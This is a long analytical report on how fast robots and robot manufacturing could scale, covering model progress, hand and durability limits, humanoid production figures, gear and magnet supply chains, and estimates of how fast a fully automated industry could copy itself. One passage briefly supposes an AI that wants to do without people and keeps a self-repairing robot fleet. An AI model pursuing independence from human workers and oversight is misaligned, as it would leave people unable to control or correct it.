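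Physical Intelligence's partners also have to do a lot of work before a robot is useful. They collect demonstrations, train the model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. The failures are ordinary, such as a garment that arrives inside out or an ingredient that falls out of a scoop. Some sites also had trouble with network connections, which matter when the model runs on a distant computer.

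A general-purpose robot, by the definition used here, would not need such preparation for each job. Today's models are better described as general starting points for making specialists. But the preparation is getting shorter. The start-up Almond spent four days preparing its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into robots of the same type. Google says its smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

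### Brains or bodies?

Ajeya Cotra thinks bad software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet. If she is right, progress could be sudden, because a company can copy better software to every robot it has sold. Better hands would take longer, since factories have to make and fit them.

Damon Binder agrees with her. In AI Frontiers, he points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. People began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. If a human brain can do skilled work through such crude hardware, an equally capable AI should be able to do the same. He adds that robots wouldn't have to hold tools made for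 human fingers, because engineers could bolt the tools straight onto the arm.

This is good evidence that skilled work doesn't require a humanlike hand, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require touch. The cable on a split hook passes some of the pull back to the wearer's shoulder, and operators of early remote manipulators could feel resistance through the mechanical linkages. Many people who use a hook also have a natural hand for delicate work. Binder's examples also provide little evidence about speed, since, as he notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

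Touch is central to the opposing view. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in an essay that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals behind human dexterity, according to a summary by Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee. If so, more demonstrations of the present kind would not teach a robot to use touch, because the recordings don't include it. Timothy B. Lee similarly says that picking things up without crushing them requires exactly the right amount of force. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars add radar and laser scanners to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

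The results of 2026 count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. π0.7 peels vegetables and folds laundry with two-fingered grippers, using camera images and joint positions but no touch sensors. Google's toolbox result also favours Cotra, since success rose from 0 to 93 per cent with a new model. If the robot was the same in both tests, as the comparison implies, its hands did not cause the earlier failures. A better test of whether robots can do without touch would be plugging in a stiff connector behind a panel, out of view of any camera.

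Another experiment by Ai and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave π0.7 a pair of heavy industrial arms that it had never used to fold laundry, and asked ten expert teleoperators to fold shirts with the same arms, also for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, even though the operators had an average of 375 hours of practice on other robots. People who can fold a shirt by hand succeed nearly every time, so most of the operators' failures must come from the arms, the remote controls or a lack of practice with them.

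The operators would probably have improved after a few days, so the experiment doesn't show how good those arms could be. But it suggests a way to settle the dispute for each task, which is to have a practised human operator and an AI control the same robot. If the human does much better, the AI is the bottleneck, but if both fail, the bottleneck is the robot's hardware.

Robot hands are improving. Google's July model can control a five-fingered hand with 22 joints well enough to tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. His view on hands is therefore fairly close to Binder's, and their main disagreement is about durability.

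### Batteries, breakdowns and repair

Lee says a typical prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways but can't land on a branch, and Lee thinks robots may likewise need a different kind of technology to match the human body.

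Binder's figures show how much durability matters. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If an elbow motor wears out after one week, the robot has saved only about $5,000. The owner might still make a profit if the repair takes a $200 part and ten minutes' work, but not if the robot has to go back to the factory. The same robot would need more than eight months to pay for itself if it worked at half a person's speed for eight hours a day.

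An AI that wanted to do without people wouldn't need a profit, but its robots would have to be able to repair one another. Suppose a robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes *R* hours of other robots' work. The share of the fleet's work left for everything else is then

1 − *R*/*T*

Robots that broke down every 40 working hours and took 10 hours to repair would spend a quarter of their working time repairing one another, which would be wasteful but sustainable. If each repair took more than 40 hours, the fleet would gradually stop working, however many robots it started with. Making spare parts would add to the work. So clumsy, fragile robots might be enough for self-sufficiency if they were easy to fix and could repair one another.

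Batteries are a smaller problem. A robot on a production line can stay plugged in, and a mobile one can swap its battery or take turns with another robot. Short battery life matters most in the scattered jobs Lee has in mind, where the robot has to carry its own power.

### What self-driving cars and delivery robots suggest

Lee is sceptical partly because of what he has seen with other robots. He says that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent, which meant making a hundredth as many mistakes. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Lee accepts that the technology now basically works, but he expects it to take years for most taxis to become driverless, because manufacturing and regulation also take time.

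Cotra sees self-driving cars as support for her view, since they mainly needed better software. But carmakers had spent a century making cars cheap and durable before anyone automated the driving. Humanoid makers are trying to develop hardware and software together, which could take longer. However, a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again, while a serious driving mistake can kill someone, so robots could take over many factory and warehouse jobs at success rates that would be unacceptable on a road.

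Delivery robots are a better example of how cost can limit the spread of robots. Starship's robot is a wheeled box that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. Lee visited a university where it operated and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human support and thin profit margins. He doesn't think the company needed any major breakthroughs.

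Robot.com started with similar machines on university campuses. Some of its new humanoids load food into the company's delivery robots, a leftover task of the sort Lee expects people to keep. Each such task that a second robot can do weakens his argument a little. But 40 robots at a dozen sites don't show that they can do it cheaply.

### Does progress in thinking carry over?

Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also run robots, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require skills like spatial reasoning and real-time control. But most remote work leaves room for mistakes and delays. An animator can redo a frame, while a robot has only a fraction of a second to catch a falling cup. Such an AI could more plausibly work out how to build and train a good controller, which would take longer but would still be enough for his conclusion.

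General models can already operate robots when there is time for reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Google's reasoning model using a robot arm to set a mug upright and put a napkin in it, without training for the task. In another demonstration, the model controlled a four-legged robot that had to step on a pedal to open a bin. It first built a simulation of the bin and practised balancing on three legs.

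Argon also scored 87 per cent on a test of reasoning about physical space, the highest of any leading model. But the test involves answering questions rather than moving objects. In the mug task, people had done much of the preparation by calibrating the camera, drawing a two-centimetre grid over its image and supplying ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place". The model chose the actions, and ordinary software moved the arm.

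π0.7 provides more direct evidence. Its image generator learned from huge amounts of material on the web, so adding its pictures gives the robot knowledge that did not come from robots. Ai and colleagues tested this by having the robot move food from a microwave to a fridge, when its training had only shown food moving from the fridge to the microwave. The pictures were critical to its success. They also helped it follow odd requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. An understanding of what the result should look like seems to carry over best, while fine control of force and timing still depends on robot data.

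Thinking models could also help with the shortage of training data that Epoch AI identified. Rao shows Argon labelling recordings in detail, judging how far a task has progressed, and turning video of people at work into simulations. People used to do much of this by hand. If AI can produce useful training data from ordinary video, the shortage could ease quickly.

Recent progress has been uneven. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* raised the best average score on RoboCasa365 by 10.8 points in July, to 57.4 per cent, but World Dreamer reached only 58.1 per cent in October. Google's gains in November were much larger, but on its own tests. Binder notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-standing problems in mathematics, so robots are not improving in step with the best thinking models.

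The cleanest way to measure how much progress in general models carries over to robots would be to put a stronger model into the same robot, keep the robot data fixed and see whether success on new tasks rises. If success kept rising with each generation of model, the fast progress of thinking models would be a good guide to how fast robots will improve. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot path if general-purpose control stagnated over the next couple of years, and she would also like to see a graph of how fast robotic hands are improving. Lee would shorten his if robots quickly became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair. Developers could help with both forecasts by publishing how many hours their robots work for paying customers before a person has to step in.

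## How fast could factories produce capable robots?

If someone released software tomorrow that let robots do most manual jobs, robot owners could install it within days, but few robots would be available to run it. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, or one for every 225,000 workers in the world. Factories would have to build many more, and at first people would run those factories.

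Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for Epoch AI how long that would take. They leave out robots that build other robots, and they assume that ordinary managers and engineers are in charge, not a superintelligence. They start from production in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
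| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so they add little physical capacity. The figure for arms is uncertain because MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, puts China's output of industrial robots at 556,000 in 2025, almost as many as Denain and Rivière count worldwide. The two sources probably define industrial robots differently.

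### Why the humanoid trend is a weak guide

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this extrapolation. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, because the larger increase takes new factories and suppliers. Most buyers have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are poor evidence of how many humanoids employers would buy for work.

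Growth has stayed fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports the firm's third-quarter count as over 16,000, which brings the nine-month total to more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, shipments for the year will reach about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. Shipments would then be doubling in nearly seven months, only a little slower than before.

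Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry committee's count of over 40,000 from China alone. Some of the gap may come from disagreement about whether small or wheeled machines are humanoids.

The counts also differ on what the robots are used for. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent of shipments. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, research and the collection of training data at over 60 per cent, with 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehouses and logistics. Both could be right if TechNode's "commercial" uses include entertainment, such as performances in theme parks. Eastmoney reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth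 in the third quarter.

About 4,000 of the robots shipped in the first half went to factories and warehouses, according to Counterpoint's figures. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If all 4,000 worked one shift a day at that rate, they could do about as much physical work as 2,000 workers.

Forecasters have been too cautious so far. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 in 2026, and Counterpoint's worldwide count had passed that number by September. For 2030, IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts more than 510,000 shipments worldwide, and TechNode's figure is 500,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), excluding robots that companies build for their own use. Growth from 54,000 to 510,000 in four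 years would be a doubling every 15 months, so these forecasters expect the pace to fall by about half. They are predicting sales of robots that improve gradually, and a sudden jump in ability would greatly change demand.

### What happened when demand jumped before

To estimate the effect of such a jump, Denain and Rivière look at cases in which war suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. They compare the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

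| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

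They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes rubber and drones. Rubber grew fastest because the industry started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to build. Drone production probably grew much faster in Ukraine than worldwide, as Ukrainian makers who started in small workshops eventually produced over 2 million a year.

Their scenario begins at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do most manual work and money stops being a constraint. By then they expect humanoid production to have slowed to a doubling every nine months and to have reached about 200,000 a year. The rest is compound growth:

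- Without a shock, output multiplies by 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 each year.
- With a shock, it multiplies by 2.5 × 1.4 ≈ 3.5 at the low end and 2.5 × 2.2 ≈ 5.5 at the high end.
- After three years it has grown 44-fold to 170-fold, to between 9 and 34 million a year.

Denain and Rivière round this to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The same method gives 15–60 million quadrupeds. The high end looks doubtful, because it requires output to grow 5.5 times a year for three years, and none of the six cases grew that fast. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks. But the market for a machine that replaces manual labour would be far larger than that for artillery shells, and manufacturers would have more money to clear bottlenecks.

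### Factories and the people to run them

Past cases can't show which part of a robot would run out first, so Denain and Rivière also work through what production requires. A company in China can build a factory in six to nine months if its budget is unlimited, but it usually takes ten to twelve. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can refit an existing car factory in six to ten months.

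Denain and Rivière base their floor space estimate on RoboFab, a humanoid factory of about 6,500 square metres owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility wants to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière lower that figure to 6,000 for their estimate, or a little under one robot per square metre a year. Car factories produce slightly over one car per square metre. At RoboFab's estimated rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

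Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the robot maker UBTECH began production in September at a 14,000-square-metre plant in Liuzhou, China, with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. That is a similar figure, about 0.7 per square metre. But at one robot every ten minutes, the line needs only about 1,700 hours to make 10,000, or roughly one shift a day for a year. Running day and night, it could make about 50,000 a year, so floor space is unlikely to be the tightest limit.

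Labour shouldn't be a bottleneck either. Denain and Rivière expect the 20 plants to need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The estimate for running them may be too low, since Agility plans 500 staff for RoboFab, and the same number of staff per square metre would mean almost 800,000. But larger plants should need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 is only slightly more than the workforce of China's chip industry, and most of the jobs would take less training.

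A factory can take longer to reach full output than to build, as Tesla is finding with its humanoid robot, Optimus. In *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, Lambert (2026) reports that the company stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in early May and converted their line to robots. By August it was building several hundred a week, about ten times as many as in the spring. It keeps most of them for testing, training and data collection, so they may not appear in counts of shipments. Managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually 20,000.

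Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that most of a Tesla line able to make 1 million humanoid robots a year was in place in October. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The refit took about half a year, in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate, but by Musk's forecast reaching full output will take at least twice as long.

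Producing capable robots could take much longer, given Musk's record. Electrek reports that he promised 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work. Tesla still doesn't publish its Optimus output. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that the row for Optimus capacity in the company's latest quarterly report is blank.

According to the same article, Musk says production started slowly because the robot has about 10,000 parts and can be built only as fast as the weakest supplier allows. Carmakers can buy most of their parts from established firms. But Musk said on an earlier call with investors, transcribed by AllMind, that Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

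### The gears that limit production

Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than a thousandth of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint.

A small electric motor spins fast with little turning force, or torque, but a robot's shoulder has to move slowly and hold a load. A reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 0.5 newton metres, a 100:1 reducer would turn the joint 30 times a minute with 50 newton metres, minus losses to friction. That is enough to hold five kilograms at arm's length, which the motor could not do alone.

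humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives typical ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 for arms and 5:1 to 10:1 for legs, and it puts motors, gears and related parts at 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a robot's components. Arms often use a strain wave gear, also called a harmonic reducer. An oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor.

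The cup has to flex millions of times without cracking. The teeth have to fit with almost no play, because a tenth of a degree of slack at the shoulder lets the hand move by more than a millimetre.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each part by the number in one robot:

| Reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
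| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

These ceilings assume that humanoids get every reducer in the world, so the practical limit is lower. Even so, the 54,000 or so humanoids of 2026 would need only about a tenth of the planetary reducers.

Tesla's figures suggest a much tighter limit. A million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, about six times current world output, according to *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (克雷西, 2026). That would put world output at around 2.3 million, a fifth of Denain and Rivière's number and enough for only 170,000 such robots a year. The two counts may include different sizes or grades of gear. Until someone reconciles them, 500,000 is a rough guide to the ceiling and could be too high or too low.

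Better hands would reduce the number of robots that factories could build from a given supply of reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if most manufacturers used similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Robots with simple grippers would avoid this increase, and π0.7's laundry folding suggests that they could do a lot of work.

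Suppliers can also expand. Makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chip production, and don't need clean rooms. Existing plans would double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. With a demand shock, Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible. Over three years, output would have to grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold each year. Wartime fighter plane output grew 2.8-fold a year, so there is good precedent for the lower part of the range.

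### What could the world make by 2030?

When Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts, their estimates are lower than those they drew from the wartime comparison. They still assume that the jump in ability comes at the end of 2027. Companies would then spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of fast production. The figures are yearly production rates at the end of 2030, not the total number of robots in use.

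| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Even the cautious estimate for humanoids is at least three times what the market forecasters expect, but it depends on robots becoming useful very soon. If they became useful at the end of 2029 instead, the factories would only just be opening in 2030. Gear makers might partly make up for the delay, since two more years of ordinary growth would give them a larger base from which to increase production.

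### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reached a number about a hundred times larger in January 2025. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, asked what would happen if carmakers switched to robots as they once switched to tanks and planes. His estimate is based on weight:

- The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms.
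- At 80 kilograms per robot, that would be about 1.7 billion robots.
- If half the capacity is lost in conversion, about 850 million remain, which he rounds to a billion.

He thinks carmakers could do this in under five years, but says it could take much longer. Without their factories, an industry that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually would need 17 years.

His case for demand rests on cost. He puts the price of a humanoid at $100,000 and assumes that it falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, a typical rate for manufactured goods. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings:

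$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

Over three years of continuous work, a $10,000 robot costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Todd expects the AI to cost up to $10 an hour at first but a negligible amount within six years. He also thinks the robot's price could eventually fall to about $2,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

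Prices have since fallen, in line with his view. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that the Chinese company Unitree cut the price of its robot from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 18 months. SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree's gross margin is still 67 per cent, which would put the cost of making the robot at about $9,000. However, buyers mostly use these robots for research and entertainment, and a machine that can do heavy work all day may cost more.

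One reader thought Todd's allowance for maintenance was far too low. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and might wear out two engines and three transmissions. The reader suggested that upkeep could cost 220 per cent of the purchase price. Even if an owner had to pay that every year, maintaining a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.50 an hour, so Todd's argument about demand still holds.

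The production estimate is weaker, because a kilogram of robot is harder to make than a kilogram of car. Commenters pointed out that humanoids have many more motors and joints for their weight, so they need more machining and assembly. Todd accepted that this might halve his figure. But with Denain and Rivière's parts list, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times current output. Car factories' presses and paint shops can't make reducers, so converting the factories wouldn't fix the main shortage.

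Final assembly may be easier. An estimate based on floor space suggests that the world's car factories could make only about 80 million robots a year, since making a robot takes slightly more space than making a car. But Tesla plans to make a million robots a year at Fremont, on a converted line that had capacity for about 100,000 cars a year. That is ten robots per car, close to the eleven that Todd's estimate implies. If Tesla gets near its target, assembly will look like the smaller problem.

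Another common objection is that the batteries would need too much lithium. Todd mentions a suggestion that a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production, which seems too high. Tesla gave an early version of Optimus a battery of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. A billion of those would total 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the 2 billion that Denain and Rivière give for today's total battery output. Roughly doubling the battery industry would still be an enormous project, but a tenfold increase would be necessary only if each robot used about 20 kilowatt-hours, around a third of an electric car's battery.

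### Kokotajlo's faster schedule

Daniel Kokotajlo largely agreed with Todd about a world without superintelligence. He recalled that combat aircraft production rose about tenfold within one or two years early in the Second World War, then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that robot production might grow from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. That would require tenfold growth in each of the five years, and Todd replied that aircraft production had not grown quite that fast. If robot production grew tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled in each of the next three, it would reach 8 million a year, which is within Denain and Rivière's plausible range.

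Kokotajlo guesses that robot production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. He imagines the AI studying two decades of data from carmakers and robotics companies and producing, within a week, a plan to refit existing factories. Six months later, those factories would be making robots at a rate of a million a year. As evidence that good management can overcome bottlenecks, he cites SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which he thinks moves about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin.

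The comparison does suggest that ordinary companies waste a lot of time. A fivefold speed-up would turn Todd's five years into one. But the first million robots would already need twice the world's planetary reducers, and output would have to grow a thousandfold in the following six months. Someone would first have to build the gear-cutting machines, and before those, the machines used to make them.

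A superintelligence could best get around this by changing the robot. It could use cables, hydraulics or low-ratio gears that are easier to make, and accept machines that are slow, stay plugged in and wear out after a year. Kokotajlo's schedule is more believable for robots like that than for robots like Optimus, but a few million robots in the first year still seems much easier to defend than a billion.

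### Which countries could scale up first?

Chinese companies shipped 95 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures cited in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The two largest, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped over 5,000 in 2025, while Fortune reports that the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

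China's lead extends to parts. Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers work in the same industrial districts, so they can test and change a component quickly. Japanese firms long dominated harmonic reducers, but The Body Problem, a newsletter on robotics, reports that the Chinese maker Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's market since 2018.

Magnets give China more direct leverage. Compact robot motors rely on strong permanent magnets that contain neodymium and other rare earths, and China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Musk said this was affecting Optimus. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, but these are usually heavier for the same torque, which matters in an arm that has to lift its own motors.

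China's supply chain has weak points too. The Body Problem notes that Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany hold 69 per cent of the Chinese market for the computer controls that guide machine tools. Chinese gear makers need such tools to expand, so Japan and Germany could slow them by restricting sales of the controls. The United States could restrict China's access to the chips that train and run the best AI models.

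American companies can build factories quickly. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla began building a second Optimus factory, in Texas, at the end of March and had most of the main steel frame up by September. Its planned capacity is 10 million robots a year. But Zhou also describes Tesla's interest in Chinese suppliers. An American factory that depended on them could stop if China withheld parts.

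If capable software appeared everywhere at once, Chinese firms could have new plants running about 15 months before Western firms that had to build from scratch. At the current doubling time of seven months, output could more than quadruple in that period. Western firms could avoid much of the delay by refitting car factories, if they had already secured enough gears and magnets to supply them.

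## How fast could a fully automated industry copy itself?

Robot factories still need people, and it takes about two decades to raise and train a new worker. If machines could do all the work, including mining ore and building the next factory, an industry could manufacture its own workforce. Its growth rate would then depend mainly on how long a set of machines takes to produce another set.

The researcher Carl Shulman made this case in a 2023 podcast interview, arguing that the supply of workers limits growth today and that robots would remove the limit. Like Forethought, he cited fast-breeding organisms as evidence that much faster copying is physically possible. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and later Damon Binder, have tried to estimate the resulting growth rates. Their estimates are all conditional on full automation and are not forecasts that it will happen.

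### Two rough estimates that give about a year

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value of a factory with what it produces. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year produces its own worth in a year. If it adds only half as much, it needs two years. So

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

A summary table in the Forethought note prints this fraction upside down, but the worked figures use it the right way up.

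They apply the method to American manufacturing, which they say produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* table lists manufacturing value added of $2.67 trillion for 2022, and NIST's *U.S. Production* gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $2.8 trillion of capital in 2022 for makers of nondurable goods alone. Adding makers of durable goods other than electronics and electrical equipment brings the total to about $4.7 trillion. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the ratio is the same in either unit (5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years).

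Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate both up and down. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but the two consider this a small problem because the most ambitious projects finish sooner. The ratio also ignores wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect robots to cost less than people, and think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh the remaining labor cost. Good AI management might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

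The ratio has other faults that partly cancel out. It ignores wear, which makes the doubling time look too short, but it also treats new machines as idle until a complete second set exists, which makes it look too long. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds and the doubling time is 0.69 times the ratio, or about 1.4 years. The capital figure may also be too high, because the official statistics count software and research as fixed assets alongside buildings and machines.

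More seriously, the manufacturing total leaves out the capital that supplies factories, such as power stations and mines. Doubling car production takes twice as much electricity and ore, so that capital has to double too.

The second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could do three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double that again because AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers:

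$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owner might spread its cost over ten years of production. If the robot population doubled every year, owners would have to recover the cost in one year, so the charge would be ten times as high.

Davidson and Hadshar judge that a doubling time of two years could absorb this, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the robot's price pays for the factory, and that the robot has to earn its full cost within *T* years. Then

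$240,000 × *T* = $100,000 × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × 10 ÷ *T*]

If the factory accounts for 30 per cent of the price, *T* is about 1.3 years. Even if it accounted for the whole price, *T* would be about two years.

Building quickly would also raise costs, since a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish new factories in weeks. With these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then allow for the possibility that half of a robot's cost pays for human office work, which AI could do cheaply, and this lowers the estimate back to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

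Their text is not entirely consistent, giving the result as "on the order of a year" in the main part and as a few years at the end of the appendix. One reason the appendix gives is that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The world's robot stock took six years to double most recently, but people were still doing most of the work of making robots.

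### What input-output tables add

A better estimate has to include the mines and power stations. An input-output table covers them by recording what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes in AI Frontiers that in 1945 Leontief projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses for its tables every five years, and the latest full set covers 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

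The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. This self-reproduction rate is the largest *g* for which every industry's product satisfies

output ≥ inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + *g* × capital in use

An imaginary economy with two products, metal and machines, shows how it works. Making $1 of either product a year requires $1 worth of machines. Each $1 of metal also uses up 20 cents of metal, and each $1 of machines uses up 50 cents of metal. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

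1. To build $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $50 of metal for the machines themselves.
2. Metalworks use up a fifth of what they make, so they have to produce $62.50 to deliver $50.
3. Together the two industries need $162.50 worth of machines.
4. Of the $100 of new machines, $16.25 replaces worn-out ones and $83.75 is left for growth.
5. The stock therefore grows at 83.75 ÷ 162.50, or about 52 per cent a year.

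This works only when the industries are in the right proportions. If the economy had too many metalworks, some of the metal would pile up unused and growth would be slower. Real tables need a computer, but the principle is the same.

### Binder's results with present methods

The first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this calculation to 398 American industries. He keeps the production methods of 2017, replaces every worker with robots and computers, and reinvests all output. His central case uses a robot body that costs $30,000. The result depends on how many hours a week the plants run:

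| Use of plants | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As surveyed today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 |

These are continuous rates, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate. A rate of 0.79 means doubling in under eleven months. Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants under conditions between those in the last two rows.

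The cost of replacing workers makes little difference in the central case. If labour were free, the around-the-clock rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85. Robots account for 1.4 per cent of output in this economy and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Most of the work is in heavy industry, with machinery rising from 1.1 to 17 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to about 20 per cent. An economy with today's mix of industries would first have to change that mix, which would take several years.

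Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. This makes sense while there are no spare workers to run extra factories.

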